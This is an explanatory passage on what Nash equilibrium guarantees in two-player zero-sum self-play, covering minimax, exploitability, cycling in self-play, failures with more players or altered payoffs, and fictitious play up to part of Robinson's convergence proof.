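# What Nash equilibrium guarantees in two-player zero-sum self-play, and what it leaves unconstrained

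## Zero-sum games, minimax strategies and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. Examples include chess, Go, two-player poker and rock-paper-scissors. Chess awards one point for a win and half a point to each player for a draw, so the scores sum to one, but subtracting half a point from both scores makes the sum zero without changing how anyone should play. Game theory's standard account of good play in such games is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies, one for each player, such that neither player could do better by switching while the other keeps the same strategy.

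Nash equilibrium matters to computer science because many of the strongest game-playing programs learned by self-play, training against copies or earlier versions of themselves. Most theorists of self-play want to know whether such training reaches an equilibrium. An equilibrium strategy guarantees only that no opponent can push the player's average payoff below a fixed amount.

### Payoff matrices and mixed strategies

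In matching pennies, two players simultaneously lay down a coin each, heads or tails up. Player 1 wins a penny from player 2 if the coins match and loses a penny to player 2 if they differ. The table gives only player 1's winnings, because player 2's are always the negative of these.

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 1 | −1 |
| **Player 1: tails** | −1 | 1 |

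This is the game's payoff matrix, $A$. Each row is a pure strategy for player 1 and each column a pure strategy for player 2. In a mixed strategy, the player chooses a pure strategy at random with specified probabilities. The strategy's support is the set of pure strategies with positive probability. If player 1 mixes with probabilities $x$ and player 2 with probabilities $y$, player 1's expected payoff is $x^{\top}Ay$, the average of the cells weighted by their probabilities. A best response is a strategy that gives the highest possible expected payoff against a fixed opponent strategy. At least one best response is always pure, because a mixed strategy's expected payoff is an average of its pure strategies' payoffs and cannot exceed the largest of them.

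Suppose player 1 shows heads with probability $p$. Player 1's expected payoff is $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ if player 2 shows heads and $1-2p$ if player 2 shows tails. The worst case is the smaller of the two, $-|2p-1|$, which player 1 maximizes at 0 by setting $p=1/2$. If player 2 shows heads with probability $q$, player 1 expects $2q-1$ from heads and $1-2q$ from tails. Player 1's best response earns the larger of these, $|2q-1|$, which player 2 minimizes at 0 by setting $q=1/2$. Player 1 can therefore guarantee an expected payoff of at least 0, and player 2 can keep it from exceeding 0, so the value of the game, $v$, is 0. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players show heads with probability $1/2$.

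The answer stops being 50/50 as soon as the payoffs lean. Let a match on heads pay 2 and leave the rest alone.

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 2 | −1 |
| **Player 1: tails** | −1 | 1 |

Player 1 now expects $2p-(1-p)=3p-1$ against heads and $1-2p$ against tails. The first rises with $p$ and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is highest where they are equal, at $p=2/5$, where both are $1/5$. If player 2 plays heads with probability $q$, player 1 expects $3q-1$ from heads and $1-2q$ from tails. The larger of these is lowest at $q=2/5$, where it is also $1/5$. The value of the game is therefore a fifth of a penny per round in player 1's favour.

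Player 1 shows heads less often, two times in five, even though heads now pays better. If player 1 still showed heads half the time, player 2 would respond by always showing tails, and player 1 would average 0. When player 1 shows tails more often, player 2 loses on average by always showing tails.

### The minimax theorem

In both games the most that player 1 could secure turned out to equal the least that player 2 could concede. von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved that this holds in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies:

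$$\max_{x}\min_{y}\; x^{\top}Ay \;=\; \min_{y}\max_{x}\; x^{\top}Ay \;=\; v$$

On the left, player 1 commits to a mix first and player 2 replies with the strategy that is worst for player 1. On the right, player 2 commits first. The left side can never exceed the right, because replying to a known mix is no worse than choosing without knowing it. The two sides are in fact equal, which is harder to prove. A strategy that attains the left-hand maximum is a maximin strategy for player 1, and one that attains the right-hand minimum is a minimax strategy for player 2. Conitzer (2016) points out in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game exactly when player 1's strategy is maximin and player 2's is minimax. The terms "equilibrium strategy" and "minimax strategy" are therefore interchangeable in this setting.

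The equality fails without randomness. If only pure strategies are allowed in matching pennies, the most player 1 can guarantee is −1 and the least player 2 can hold player 1 to is +1, because whoever commits first loses the penny. *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games* (2023) describes the theorem as significant because it shows that knowing the other side's choice gives no advantage once players may flip coins. "Choice" here means the list of probabilities, since a player 2 who could see how player 1's coin had landed would still win every time.

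*John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) traces the original reasoning, which ran in the same order. Von Neumann first looked for a pair of pure strategies at which the maximin and minimax values are equal. He saw that such a pair need not exist, so he let each player choose a strategy by fixing probabilities and drawing a numbered ticket from an urn. Kjeldsen also mentions a complaint that the result is too defensive, since it identifies the best a player can do in the worst possible case. Much of what an equilibrium leaves open is related to this complaint.

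Conitzer sets out the problem of finding an equilibrium strategy for a matrix as a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. The goal is to choose player 1's probabilities so that a number $v_1$ is as large as possible, while every column gives player 1 an expected payoff of at least $v_1$. Computers can solve such programs in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix, but the matrix itself can be very large.

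### Turns and hidden information

Von Neumann defined a strategy as a complete plan covering every situation that could come up, which let him write any finite game as a matrix, however many turns it has. But the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of decision points. A player with 20 decision points and two actions at each has $2^{20}$ pure strategies, so the matrix has over a million rows.

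Researchers therefore usually represent such a game as a tree. The nodes are positions, the branches are actions or chance events such as the deal of the cards, and the end points carry the payoffs. If players lack some information, the tree also groups positions into information sets, each containing the positions that a player cannot tell apart when choosing an action. In poker, an information set contains every position with the same betting and the same cards in the player's hand, whatever the opponent holds. The player must choose each action with the same probability at every position in the set.

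Simultaneous moves fit the same scheme. In *OpenSpiel*, a paper on a software library for games research, Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019) turn rock-paper-scissors into a turn-based game. The first player writes a choice on paper and lays it face down, and then the second player does the same. The second player doesn't know which of the three choices the first player made, so the three resulting positions form a single information set.

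A behavioural strategy gives a probability distribution over actions at each information set, so the player with 20 two-way decisions needs 20 numbers instead of a million. If the player has perfect recall, meaning that they never forget what they did or knew earlier in the game, every mixed strategy has a behavioural counterpart that produces the same outcomes with the same probabilities. The minimax theorem therefore holds for behavioural strategies too. The game trees can still be enormous. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026) use phantom tic-tac-toe, in which neither player sees the other's marks. It has about 20 billion positions and 6 million information sets. Its value is about 0.667 to the first player, so an equilibrium strategy for the second player guarantees an expected loss of at most about 0.667, and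 no strategy can guarantee a smaller one.

Averaging behavioural strategies separately at each decision can give a different strategy from picking one of them at random before the game, which matters for training methods whose output is an average. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), a thesis on game-playing algorithms, works through a case of this kind. Suppose a player reaches some position only by making two particular moves. One strategy makes each move with probability 0.8 and reaches the position 64% of the time. Another makes each with probability 0.2 and reaches it 4% of the time. A player who tosses a fair coin before the game to pick between them reaches it 34% of the time. Averaging the probabilities separately at each decision gives 0.5 for each move, so the player reaches it 25% of the time. A correct average weights each strategy's choices at a position by how likely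 that strategy is to reach it.

### Exploitability and the duality gap

The exploitability of a strategy is how far its expected payoff falls below the value against its worst opponent. For player 1's strategy $x$ and player 2's strategy $y$, with each measured from its own player's side:

$$e_1(x)=v-\min_{y'}\,x^{\top}Ay' \qquad\qquad e_2(y)=\max_{x'}\,x'^{\top}Ay-v$$

Neither can be negative, and each is zero exactly when the strategy is an equilibrium strategy. Adding them gives the duality gap of the pair, also known as NashConv:

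$$\text{gap}(x,y)=\max_{x'}\,x'^{\top}Ay-\min_{y'}\,x^{\top}Ay'$$

The game's value does not appear in the formula for the gap, so anyone who can compute two best responses can compute the gap without solving the game. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, use the gap to measure distance from equilibrium.

In the original matching pennies, suppose player 1 flips a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Against the worst opponent, who always shows tails, player 1 averages $1-2(0.6)=-0.2$. The value of the game is 0, so this strategy's exploitability is 0.2. If player 2 uses a fair coin, the gap is also 0.2. If player 2's coin has the same 60% bias, player 1 could average 0.2 by always showing heads, so player 2's exploitability is also 0.2 and the gap is 0.4.

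Lanctot and colleagues calculate the gap by adding up how much each player could gain by changing strategy while the other's strategy stays fixed. With the two biased coins, player 1 averages 0.04 per round and could raise that to 0.2, a gain of 0.16. Player 2 could go from −0.04 to 0.2, a gain of 0.24. These gains differ from the exploitabilities, but they still add up to 0.4. A pair of strategies is an ε-equilibrium if neither player's gain exceeds ε, so these two coins form a 0.24-equilibrium.

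Published exploitability figures need careful reading because papers define the term differently, sometimes by a factor of two that is easy to miss in a graph. Lanctot and colleagues and Rudolph and colleagues define exploitability as half the gap, so the two biased coins would score 0.2. This is what a worst-case opponent would win on average by playing each seat half the time. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses the same word for the undivided sum, 0.4. *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses it for a single strategy's worst-case return, and uses "NashConv" for the pair's total. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), a replication study, notes that the original papers might use either the halved or the undivided version, and adopts the halved one throughout for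 consistency.

Computing an exact figure requires a pass through the whole game tree. *NashDreamer* (2026) takes the trained program's probabilities at every information set and computes each player's best response over the full tree, with chance events at their true probabilities. It reports the undivided NashConv. For games too big for this, researchers freeze the strategy and train a second program to beat it. The second program's winnings are only a lower bound, since a better opponent may exist.

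Exploitability is a crude measure of skill, even when computed exactly. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* compares a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both lose to a worst-case opponent, so they have the same exploitability.

### Self-play and the rock-paper-scissors cycle

In self-play, a learner plays against current or past versions of itself or of its training partner. It shifts its strategy towards whatever gave higher payoffs, and its opponents change along with it. In the simplest scheme, the opponent is always the latest version. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls this vanilla self-play. It keeps the opponent strong enough to be useful, since a learner gets almost no signal from opponents far weaker than itself (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019, *Open-ended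 Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*).

Each round of training produces a version that beats the one before. This is progress only if beating the latest version means beating the earlier ones too, as it would if every player had a single rating and the higher rating always won. Rock-paper-scissors has no such ratings. If a learner starts by always playing rock and each round trains a best response to the latest version, it moves to paper, then scissors, then back to rock after three rounds, even though each version always beats its predecessor. Every version in this cycle has an exploitability of 1, the most the game allows, while the equilibrium, which plays each action a third of the time, has an exploitability of 0.

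This cycling apparently occurs even when players don't jump all the way to a best response each time. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) tracks a learner that moves by small steps in matching pennies, and its probability of showing heads orbits the 50/50 point without settling there. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) trained agents on a variant of rock-paper-scissors against their latest versions and found cycling between winning and losing across almost all the saved versions.

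The problem also arises in games of perfect information. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* gives a small example in which two players who keep best-responding to each other's last strategy alternate between strategies forever. A best response only has to be good against the last opponent, so it may contain a blunder at a position that opponent never reached. The thesis proves that if such a sequence stops changing, it has reached an equilibrium, but the sequence may never stop changing.

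Averaging the learner's strategies over time can help. In the rock-paper-scissors cycle, the learner plays the three actions equally often over each full lap, so its average strategy is the equilibrium even though no single version is close to it. But this doesn't always work, and in the thesis's example the average is also highly exploitable. Researchers who wanted a proof of convergence had to change what the learner responds to, or how it responds. Rudolph and colleagues say that most deep-learning work on games with hidden information adapts one of three older procedures that come with such proofs: fictitious play, double oracle and counterfactual regret minimisation. They suspect that simpler self-play methods, properly tuned, do at least as well in practice, but this is a hypothesis about experiments and carries no guarantee.

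## What an equilibrium strategy secures, and on what conditions

The guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. Let $(x^*,y^*)$ be a Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, and let $u$ be player 1's expected payoff when both players follow it. Player 1 has no better reply to $y^*$ than $x^*$, and player 2 has no better reply to $x^*$ than $y^*$. Because player 2 gains exactly what player 1 loses, these two facts give

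$$x^{\top}Ay^*\;\le\;u\;\le\;x^{*\top}Ay\qquad\text{for every }x\text{ and every }y.$$

The right-hand half is the guarantee that player 1's expected payoff from playing $x^*$ is at least $u$, whatever player 2 does. The value of the game, $v$, is therefore at least $u$. Player 2 can hold player 1 to at most $u$ by playing $y^*$, so $v$ is also at most $u$, and the two are equal. This argument works for any equilibrium, so all equilibria give player 1 the same expected payoff.

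Player 1 expects at least $v$ from playing $x^*$ even if player 2 has studied $x^*$ in advance, blunders, or changes strategy every round. In a long match, this holds for each new round whatever happened in the earlier ones, provided player 1 makes a fresh random draw from $x^*$ each time.

Equilibrium strategies are also interchangeable, meaning that player 1's strategy from one equilibrium and player 2's strategy from another together form an equilibrium. Suppose $(x^\circ,y^\circ)$ is a second equilibrium, and player 1 plays $x^*$ from the first while player 2 plays $y^\circ$ from the second. Player 1's expected payoff is at least $v$, because $x^*$ guarantees that much, and at most $v$, because $y^\circ$ prevents player 1 from getting more. Neither player could do better by switching, so $(x^*,y^\circ)$ is an equilibrium too. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the six-player poker program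 Pluribus, describe this as a special property of two-player zero-sum games. Two teams can compute equilibria separately, without agreeing on which one, and their programs will still be in equilibrium when they play each other.

### Approximate equilibria and alternating seats

Training on a large game usually stops short of an exact equilibrium. Suppose it stops at an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium $(x,y)$, and let $u$ now stand for player 1's expected payoff from that pair. Player 1's best response to $y$ earns at least $v$, since player 2 has no strategy that holds player 1 below $v$. Switching to it gains player 1 at most $\varepsilon$, so $u\ge v-\varepsilon$. Player 2's best response to $x$ then takes at most another $\varepsilon$ from player 1:

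$$\min_{y'}\,x^{\top}Ay'\;\ge\;u-\varepsilon\;\ge\;v-2\varepsilon$$

The same reasoning applies to player 2 with the roles swapped. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, give a version with a single $\varepsilon$, because they measure the shortfall from $u$, the payoff in training, rather than from the value of the game.

The factor of two is sometimes needed, as in this game:

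| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: top** | 0 | 0 |
| **Player 1: bottom** | −1 | −2 |

The value of the game is 0, which player 1 secures by playing top. At bottom and left, player 1 could gain 1 by switching to top and player 2 could gain 1 by switching to right, so $\varepsilon=1$. Bottom loses 2 against right, which is $2\varepsilon$ below the value, so the bound is exact here. It is often looser. The two 60% coins in matching pennies formed a 0.24-equilibrium, so the bound allows an exploitability of 0.48, but each coin's actual exploitability was 0.2.

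A player who secures the value of a game can still expect to lose, as the second player in phantom tic-tac-toe does. But if the opponents swap seats after every game, a player with an equilibrium strategy for each seat expects at least $v$ in one and at least $-v$ in the other, which averages to at least 0. Brown and Sandholm describe equilibrium play as unbeatable on the condition that the players alternate sides or the rules favour neither side. For an approximate equilibrium, the average is at least minus half the duality gap. That gap is at most $2\varepsilon$ in an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, so a player who alternates seats expects to lose an average of at most $\varepsilon$ per game.

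### Exactly opposed payoffs

The proof's step from "player 2 cannot gain by switching" to "player 2 cannot push player 1 below $u$" is valid only if hurting player 1 is the same as helping player 2. MacQueen and Wright give a coordination game where it isn't. Two players each choose a or b, and both get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Both choosing a is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing b. If one player learned a in self-play and the other learned b, each is playing its part of an equilibrium, but both score 0. A player who tossed a coin would have expected 0.5 against anyone. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, note more generally that outside zero-sum games such a mismatch can leave both players below what each could have secured alone.

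The guarantee can fail even when a game has only one equilibrium. Each cell in the next table gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: top** | 1, 3 | 2, 1 |
| **Player 1: bottom** | 3, 0 | 0, 2 |

In the only equilibrium both players mix evenly, and player 1 expects 1.5. If player 2 always plays right, player 1's even mix has an expected payoff of only 1, and player 2 loses nothing by switching. Player 1 could have guaranteed an expected 1.5 against any opponent by playing top three times in four. Hargreaves Heap and Seven recall that the game theorist Robert Aumann saw little reason for anyone to play the equilibrium in games like this, where the cautious, maximin strategy guarantees as much as a player expects in equilibrium. They also describe games in which both players do strictly better when both play maximin than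 in any equilibrium. This remains true after small changes to the payoffs, and such games exist whenever both players have at least two actions and one has at least three.

Scoring rules can stop a game from being zero-sum even if the rules of play stay the same. If a league awards three points for a win and one for a draw, the two players receive three points in total when one of them wins but two when they draw. Two players who took turns losing would average 1.5 points each per game, compared with 1 if they always drew.

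### Only two players

With a third player, the guarantee can fail even though the payoffs still sum to zero. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang et al., 2024) uses a voting game in which three players each choose 0 or 1. If all three agree, nobody wins or loses. Otherwise, the two in the majority get 1/2 each and the third player loses 1. Everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing 1. A learner that settled on 0 in self-play therefore loses 1 every round against two opponents who settled on 1. Tossing a coin cuts its expected loss to 1/2 per round. No strategy chosen in advance can guarantee a smaller expected loss, even though the rules treat all three players alike.

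In a symmetric zero-sum game, a learner that knows its opponents' strategies can break even by copying them if they all play the same way. Ge and colleagues prove that in some of these games, opponents with fixed but different strategies can hold the learner below an equal share whatever it does, even if it knows those strategies. Their guarantee of an equal share therefore requires the opponents to all use the same strategy and change it slowly enough for the learner to model them.

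Self-play adds a further difficulty outside two-player zero-sum games, because copies that train together may come to coordinate through their shared history. MacQueen and Wright show this in a two-player game that is not zero-sum. If both players choose a, the first gets 1 and the second gets 0. If both choose b, the payoffs are reversed, and if their choices differ, each loses 1. A training history split evenly between the two matching outcomes gives each player 0.5 on average. But each player's own strategy in that history is to choose a or b with equal probability, and if the players do so independently, each gets −0.25 on average.

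MacQueen and Wright then ask which multiplayer games keep some of the two-player guarantee. They start with games made up of pairwise constant-sum games. Each player plays one against every other player, uses the same strategy in all of them and adds up the results. This structure removes the problem with correlation but doesn't make an equilibrium strategy safe, as their game Offense-Defense shows. Player 0 can relax or defend, while players 1 and 2 can each attack player 0 or attack each other. Attacking player 0 while player 0 relaxes takes $\beta$ from player 0, and attacking a rival who is attacking player 0 takes $\beta$ from that rival. If player 0 relaxes and the other two attack each other, everyone gets 0 and the players are in equilibrium. An attacker who switched to player 0 would gain nothing, winning $\beta$ from player 0 and losing $\beta$ to the rival. But if both attackers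 switch, player 0 loses $2\beta$ by playing the equilibrium strategy.

The weakness is that the players are in equilibrium overall without being in equilibrium pair by pair. MacQueen and Wright measure this by $\gamma$, the most that any player could gain in a single pairwise game by switching when the whole group is at or near an equilibrium. A second number, $\delta$, measures how far any payoff in the real game can differ from the payoff in the nearest game made of pairs. Their theorem applies to self-play by any algorithm that, in the long run, does at least as well as the best fixed strategy in hindsight. With $n$ players, the resulting strategy's payoff against the worst new opponents falls below its payoff with its training partners by at most

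$$(n-1)\gamma+2\delta.$$

In Offense-Defense $\gamma$ is $\beta$ and $\delta$ is 0, so the bound is $2\beta$, exactly what player 0 stands to lose.

MacQueen and Wright tested the idea on three-player Leduc poker, a miniature game with eight cards and two rounds of betting, using strategies from many self-play runs that differed only in their random starting points. Near those strategies, $\delta$ averaged 0.009 and $\gamma$ averaged 0.004. The resulting bounds were about 2.5 times as large as the worst losses the strategies suffered against one another. Both $\delta$ and $\gamma$ were much higher in a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which separately trained players often fail to understand each other's conventions. The poker result is encouraging but narrow, since it covers only opponents trained by the same method. They conjecture that full-size multiplayer poker has the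 same structure, which would help to explain why Pluribus did so well without a guarantee, but the game is too large for them to check.

### The trained game, private randomness and averages

An equilibrium strategy's guarantee holds only in the game with the payoffs and actions used to compute it. Suppose a player learns rock-paper-scissors, mixes the three actions equally, and then meets opponents who can also play "well", which beats rock and scissors and loses to paper. Against "well", this strategy wins a third of the time and loses two thirds, for an expected loss of 1/3 per round, even though the enlarged game still has a value of 0 when both players can use the new action.

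Errors in the payoffs cause only a bounded loss. If every payoff in the real game is within $\delta$ of the payoff in training, the trained strategy secures at least $v-\delta$, and the real game's value is at most $v+\delta$. The strategy's exploitability in the real game is therefore at most $2\delta$. No comparable bound holds for an action that training left out, because nothing limits how much the new action might win.

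Poker programs routinely simplify the betting, and a two-player program that does so has a guarantee only for the simplified game. No-limit Texas hold'em, in the form that Pluribus played, allows any whole-dollar bet from $100 to $10,000, but Pluribus considered only between one and 14 sizes at each decision. Brown and Sandholm discuss an opponent who bets $150 when the program has trained only on $100 and $200. Pluribus generally computed a new response during play, though in the first betting round it rounded a bet to a size it had trained on if the two were close. Because Pluribus played with six players, it would have had no guarantee even without simplifying the betting.

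The player's random draws must also stay private. In matching pennies, if player 2 sees all of player 1's coin tosses in time to react, player 1 loses every round. If player 2 sees only 10% of them, player 1 loses those rounds, breaks even in the others and averages −0.1. *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (2017) shows more generally that, in repeated games where player 1's source of randomness leaks, the payoff player 1 can secure depends on how much uncertainty remains about the source once player 2 has seen the leaked part. Player 1 can secure this payoff without knowing which bits leaked. A program that always takes its most probable action, perhaps because somebody turned off sampling to make it look more consistent, is as predictable as one whose draws have all leaked.

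The guarantee also applies only to the average payoff. A player who chooses by tossing a fair coin in matching pennies has a 50% chance of losing any particular round and about a 46% chance of being behind after 100 rounds, however the opponent plays. A player who would be ruined by losing ten pennies cares about more than the expected number of pennies. The payoffs could be rewritten to reflect that, but if both players fear ruin, their interests are no longer exactly opposed and the game is no longer zero-sum.

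### Whether to play it against a naive opponent

Even when all these conditions hold, it isn't obvious that a player should want the guarantee. Against someone who shows heads 70% of the time, player 1 expects 0 from a fair coin and 0.4 from always showing heads. Against an opponent who plays the equilibrium strategy, both earn 0. The fair coin only protects player 1 against an opponent who notices a pattern and exploits it.

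In *Theory of the Reluctant Duelist* (1956), Daniel Ellsberg objected that minimax play is too defensive to be the general rule of rational behaviour. He thought it suited someone forced into a game who only wanted to lose as little as possible. A columnist for the American Mathematical Society replies that the logic of minimax is hard to fault, using a game in which one player can get at least 0 by calling heads and might get 1.

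That reply seems right for a player who knows nothing about the opponent, but weaker for one who has seen the opponent show heads 70 times in 100. How much weaker depends on how confident the player is that the habit will continue. If the only other possibility is that the opponent has caught on and now always shows tails, always showing heads is the better choice only when player 1 is more than about 71% confident that the habit persists.

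Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, ask what players would have to know for an equilibrium to arise. Each player picks a definite action rather than randomising, and a mixed strategy represents the other player's uncertain belief about that action, called a conjecture. A player is rational if the chosen action maximises expected payoff given that player's conjecture. With two players, if each knows both payoff functions, knows that the other is rational and knows the other's conjecture, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

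The proof considers any action that player 2 thinks player 1 might choose. Player 2 knows that player 1 is rational and knows what player 1 expects, so the action must be a best response to player 1's conjecture. The same holds for any action that player 1 thinks player 2 might choose, with the roles reversed. Each conjecture therefore contains only best responses to the other, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

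Rationality alone does not guarantee that the players' conjectures are in equilibrium. In matching pennies, suppose player 1 wants the coins to match, player 2 wants them to differ, and each expects the other to show heads. Player 1 rationally shows heads and player 2 rationally shows tails, but their conjectures are not in equilibrium. If player 1 had known what player 2 expected, and that player 2 was rational, player 1 would have predicted tails.

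Aumann and Brandenburger concede that knowing what another person thinks is a strong assumption. As an example of how it could hold, they describe a car buyer who knows the salesman's statistics about customers. They present their framework as a description of what players do and believe, not as advice. It therefore does not address the case Ellsberg raised, in which the opponent's rationality is in doubt.

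Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, try to do without that knowledge. They consider rules that pick out a set of plausible actions for each player, in the full game and in every smaller game made by removing actions. They impose two axioms on such a rule. Rationality requires a single belief about the opponent that makes all of a player's plausible actions best responses. Inheritance requires that plausible actions stay plausible when only implausible ones are removed.

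Matching pennies shows how the axioms work together. Suppose heads is the only plausible action for each player under the rule. If we remove player 1's tails, which is implausible, then by inheritance heads must still be plausible for player 2. But player 2 now faces an opponent who can only show heads, so the only rational reply is tails. Every other choice that leaves out an action fails in a similar way, so both actions must be plausible for both players.

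The general proof first removes only player 2's implausible actions. By inheritance, player 1's plausible actions remain plausible, and by rationality they are all best responses to a single belief $q$ about what player 2 will do, where $q$ involves only player 2's plausible actions. Removing only player 1's implausible actions instead gives a matching belief $p$ about player 1. Each belief involves only best responses to the other, so $(p,q)$ is a Nash equilibrium. For almost all payoff matrices, a zero-sum game has a unique equilibrium, and Brandl and Brandt show that the plausible actions are then exactly those in its support. In the exceptional matrices, the plausible sets contain the support of some equilibrium and may also include other best responses to it. These exceptions matter for games with many turns, because plans that differ only at positions nobody reaches have identical payoffs.

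The theorem leaves the probabilities within the support completely open. Always showing heads in matching pennies is consistent with both axioms, although its exploitability is 1, the worst possible. So the axioms do not justify the 50/50 mix, and it is the mix that secures the value. They do limit how far a player may go to take advantage of a weak opponent. Add a gamble to player 1's options:

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
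|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 1 | −1 |
| **Player 1: tails** | −1 | 1 |
| **Player 1: gamble** | 3 | −4 |

The gamble loses 0.5 on average against a fair coin, so an equilibrium strategy never uses it. It wins 0.9 on average against the player who shows heads 70% of the time, more than twice what heads wins, but it is still implausible by the theorem.

Someone on Ellsberg's side would probably reject inheritance. Suppose the gamble is player 1's only plausible action, while player 2 might show either side of the coin. This is consistent with rationality, since the gamble is the best response to a 70% chance of heads, and player 2 would be indifferent if they expected a fair coin. It violates inheritance, because if the gamble were player 1's only available action, player 2 would certainly show tails. But a naive player 2 may not expect the gamble. Inheritance treats an action that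 player 1 won't choose as one that player 1 can't choose, and the naive opponent knows only what player 1 *can* do.

Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that their reading assumes the players share an understanding that judgments of plausibility persist when implausible actions drop out. They also prove that inheritance can replace common knowledge of rationality in an older argument, which allows any action that survives repeated elimination of dominated actions. That argument lets each action rest on a different belief, and it would permit the gamble. A critic could therefore also accept inheritance but object to requiring that a single belief support all of a player's plausible actions.

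For practical reasons, people who build game-playing programs have mostly tried to approximate an equilibrium rather than exploit opponents' weaknesses. Brown and Sandholm report that every superhuman system up to 2019 in the two-player zero-sum games they list, including checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker, came from this approach. Outside small games, the existing methods of exploiting an opponent needed too many rounds of observation to compete with humans. A program that shifts towards exploitation also becomes exploitable itself, because its opponent can change strategy at any moment to take advantage of the shift.

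## Fictitious play

Fictitious play is the oldest self-play method with a proof that it approaches an equilibrium. Brown (1949) proposed it in *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, and published it two years later. Each player responds to the opponent's whole record of play. A learner that trains only against its opponent's latest version can cycle through the same strategies, as happened in rock-paper-scissors.

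The first round's actions are arbitrary. After that, each player counts how often the opponent has used each action, treats these frequencies as a mixed strategy, and plays a pure best response to it. Let $x_t$ and $y_t$ be the two players' frequencies after $t$ rounds. In the next round, player 1 picks a row $i$ and player 2 a column $j$ such that

$$i\in\arg\max_{i'}\,(Ay_t)_{i'}\qquad\qquad j\in\arg\min_{j'}\,(x_t^{\top}A)_{j'}$$

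and the frequencies move slightly towards the new actions:

$$x_{t+1}=\frac{t}{t+1}\,x_t+\frac{1}{t+1}\,e_i\qquad\qquad y_{t+1}=\frac{t}{t+1}\,y_t+\frac{1}{t+1}\,e_j$$

Here $e_i$ is the strategy of always playing $i$. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) interprets this as each player assuming that the opponent uses the same mixed strategy every round and estimating that strategy from past play. The assumption is false because the opponent is also adapting, so it isn't obvious that the procedure should work. Each round requires only a best response, which a learning program can approximate. Researchers later used this property to build neural fictitious self-play, a version that uses neural networks.

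### Eight rounds of matching pennies

Suppose both players start with heads, and a player with two equally good replies shows heads. The counts give heads first, then tails.

| Round | Player 1 shows | Player 2 shows | Player 1's count | Player 2's count | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | heads | 1–0 | 1–0 | 2 |
| 2 | heads | tails | 2–0 | 1–1 | 1 |
| 3 | heads (tie) | tails | 3–0 | 1–2 | 1.33 |
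| 4 | tails | tails | 3–1 | 1–3 | 1 |
| 5 | tails | tails | 3–2 | 1–4 | 0.8 |
| 6 | tails | tails | 3–3 | 1–5 | 0.67 |
| 7 | tails | heads (tie) | 3–4 | 2–5 | 0.57 |
| 8 | tails | heads | 3–5 | 3–5 | 0.5 |

In this game, the exploitability of a player's frequencies is the difference between the shares of heads and tails. After eight rounds it is 2/8 for each player, so the gap is 0.5. In the long run the gap shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{2/t}$, but it rises in some rounds, such as round 3, when player 1 breaks a tie in favour of heads.

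The actions never settle. Player 1 shows heads for three rounds, tails for seven, heads for eleven and tails for fifteen, and every later streak is four rounds longer than the one before. An opponent who knew the procedure could predict each action and win every round. Only the mix of heads and tails over the whole run approaches the equilibrium, so a player who wants the guarantee has to stop the procedure and choose at random with the recorded frequencies.

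### Robinson's theorem

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the duality gap of the frequencies tends to zero in every finite two-player zero-sum game, regardless of the players' opening moves and how they break ties. The frequencies therefore converge to the set of equilibria.

*Brown's Original Fictitious Play* (Berger, 2007) points out that Brown's players moved in turn, so one responded to a record that already included the other's latest action. In most later work, both players move at once, as in the table. Robinson's proof covers both versions, and the alternating one seemed to converge faster in her numerical examples. Her theorem depends on the game being zero-sum. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* describes a non-zero-sum variation on rock-paper-scissors, found by Lloyd Shapley in 1964, in which fictitious play never converges to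 an equilibrium.

The proof uses a running total for every action. A row's total is what player 1 would have earned by playing it in every round so far. A column's total is what player 1 would have earned if player 2 had always played that column. Player 1 next plays the row with the largest total, and player 2 plays the column with the smallest. Let $D_t$ be the largest row total minus the smallest column total. It equals $t$ times the duality gap, so Robinson had to show that $D_t$ grows more slowly than $t$.

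Robinson argued by induction on the size of the matrix. If each player has only one action, $D_t$ is always zero. For a larger matrix, she assumed that the theorem holds for every matrix left after deleting rows or columns, and chose a target gap $\varepsilon$. There is then a number of rounds, $t^*$, over which $D$ grows by less than $\tfrac12\varepsilon t^*$ in any of these smaller games. She cut the run into blocks of $t^*$ rounds and considered what can happen in a block.

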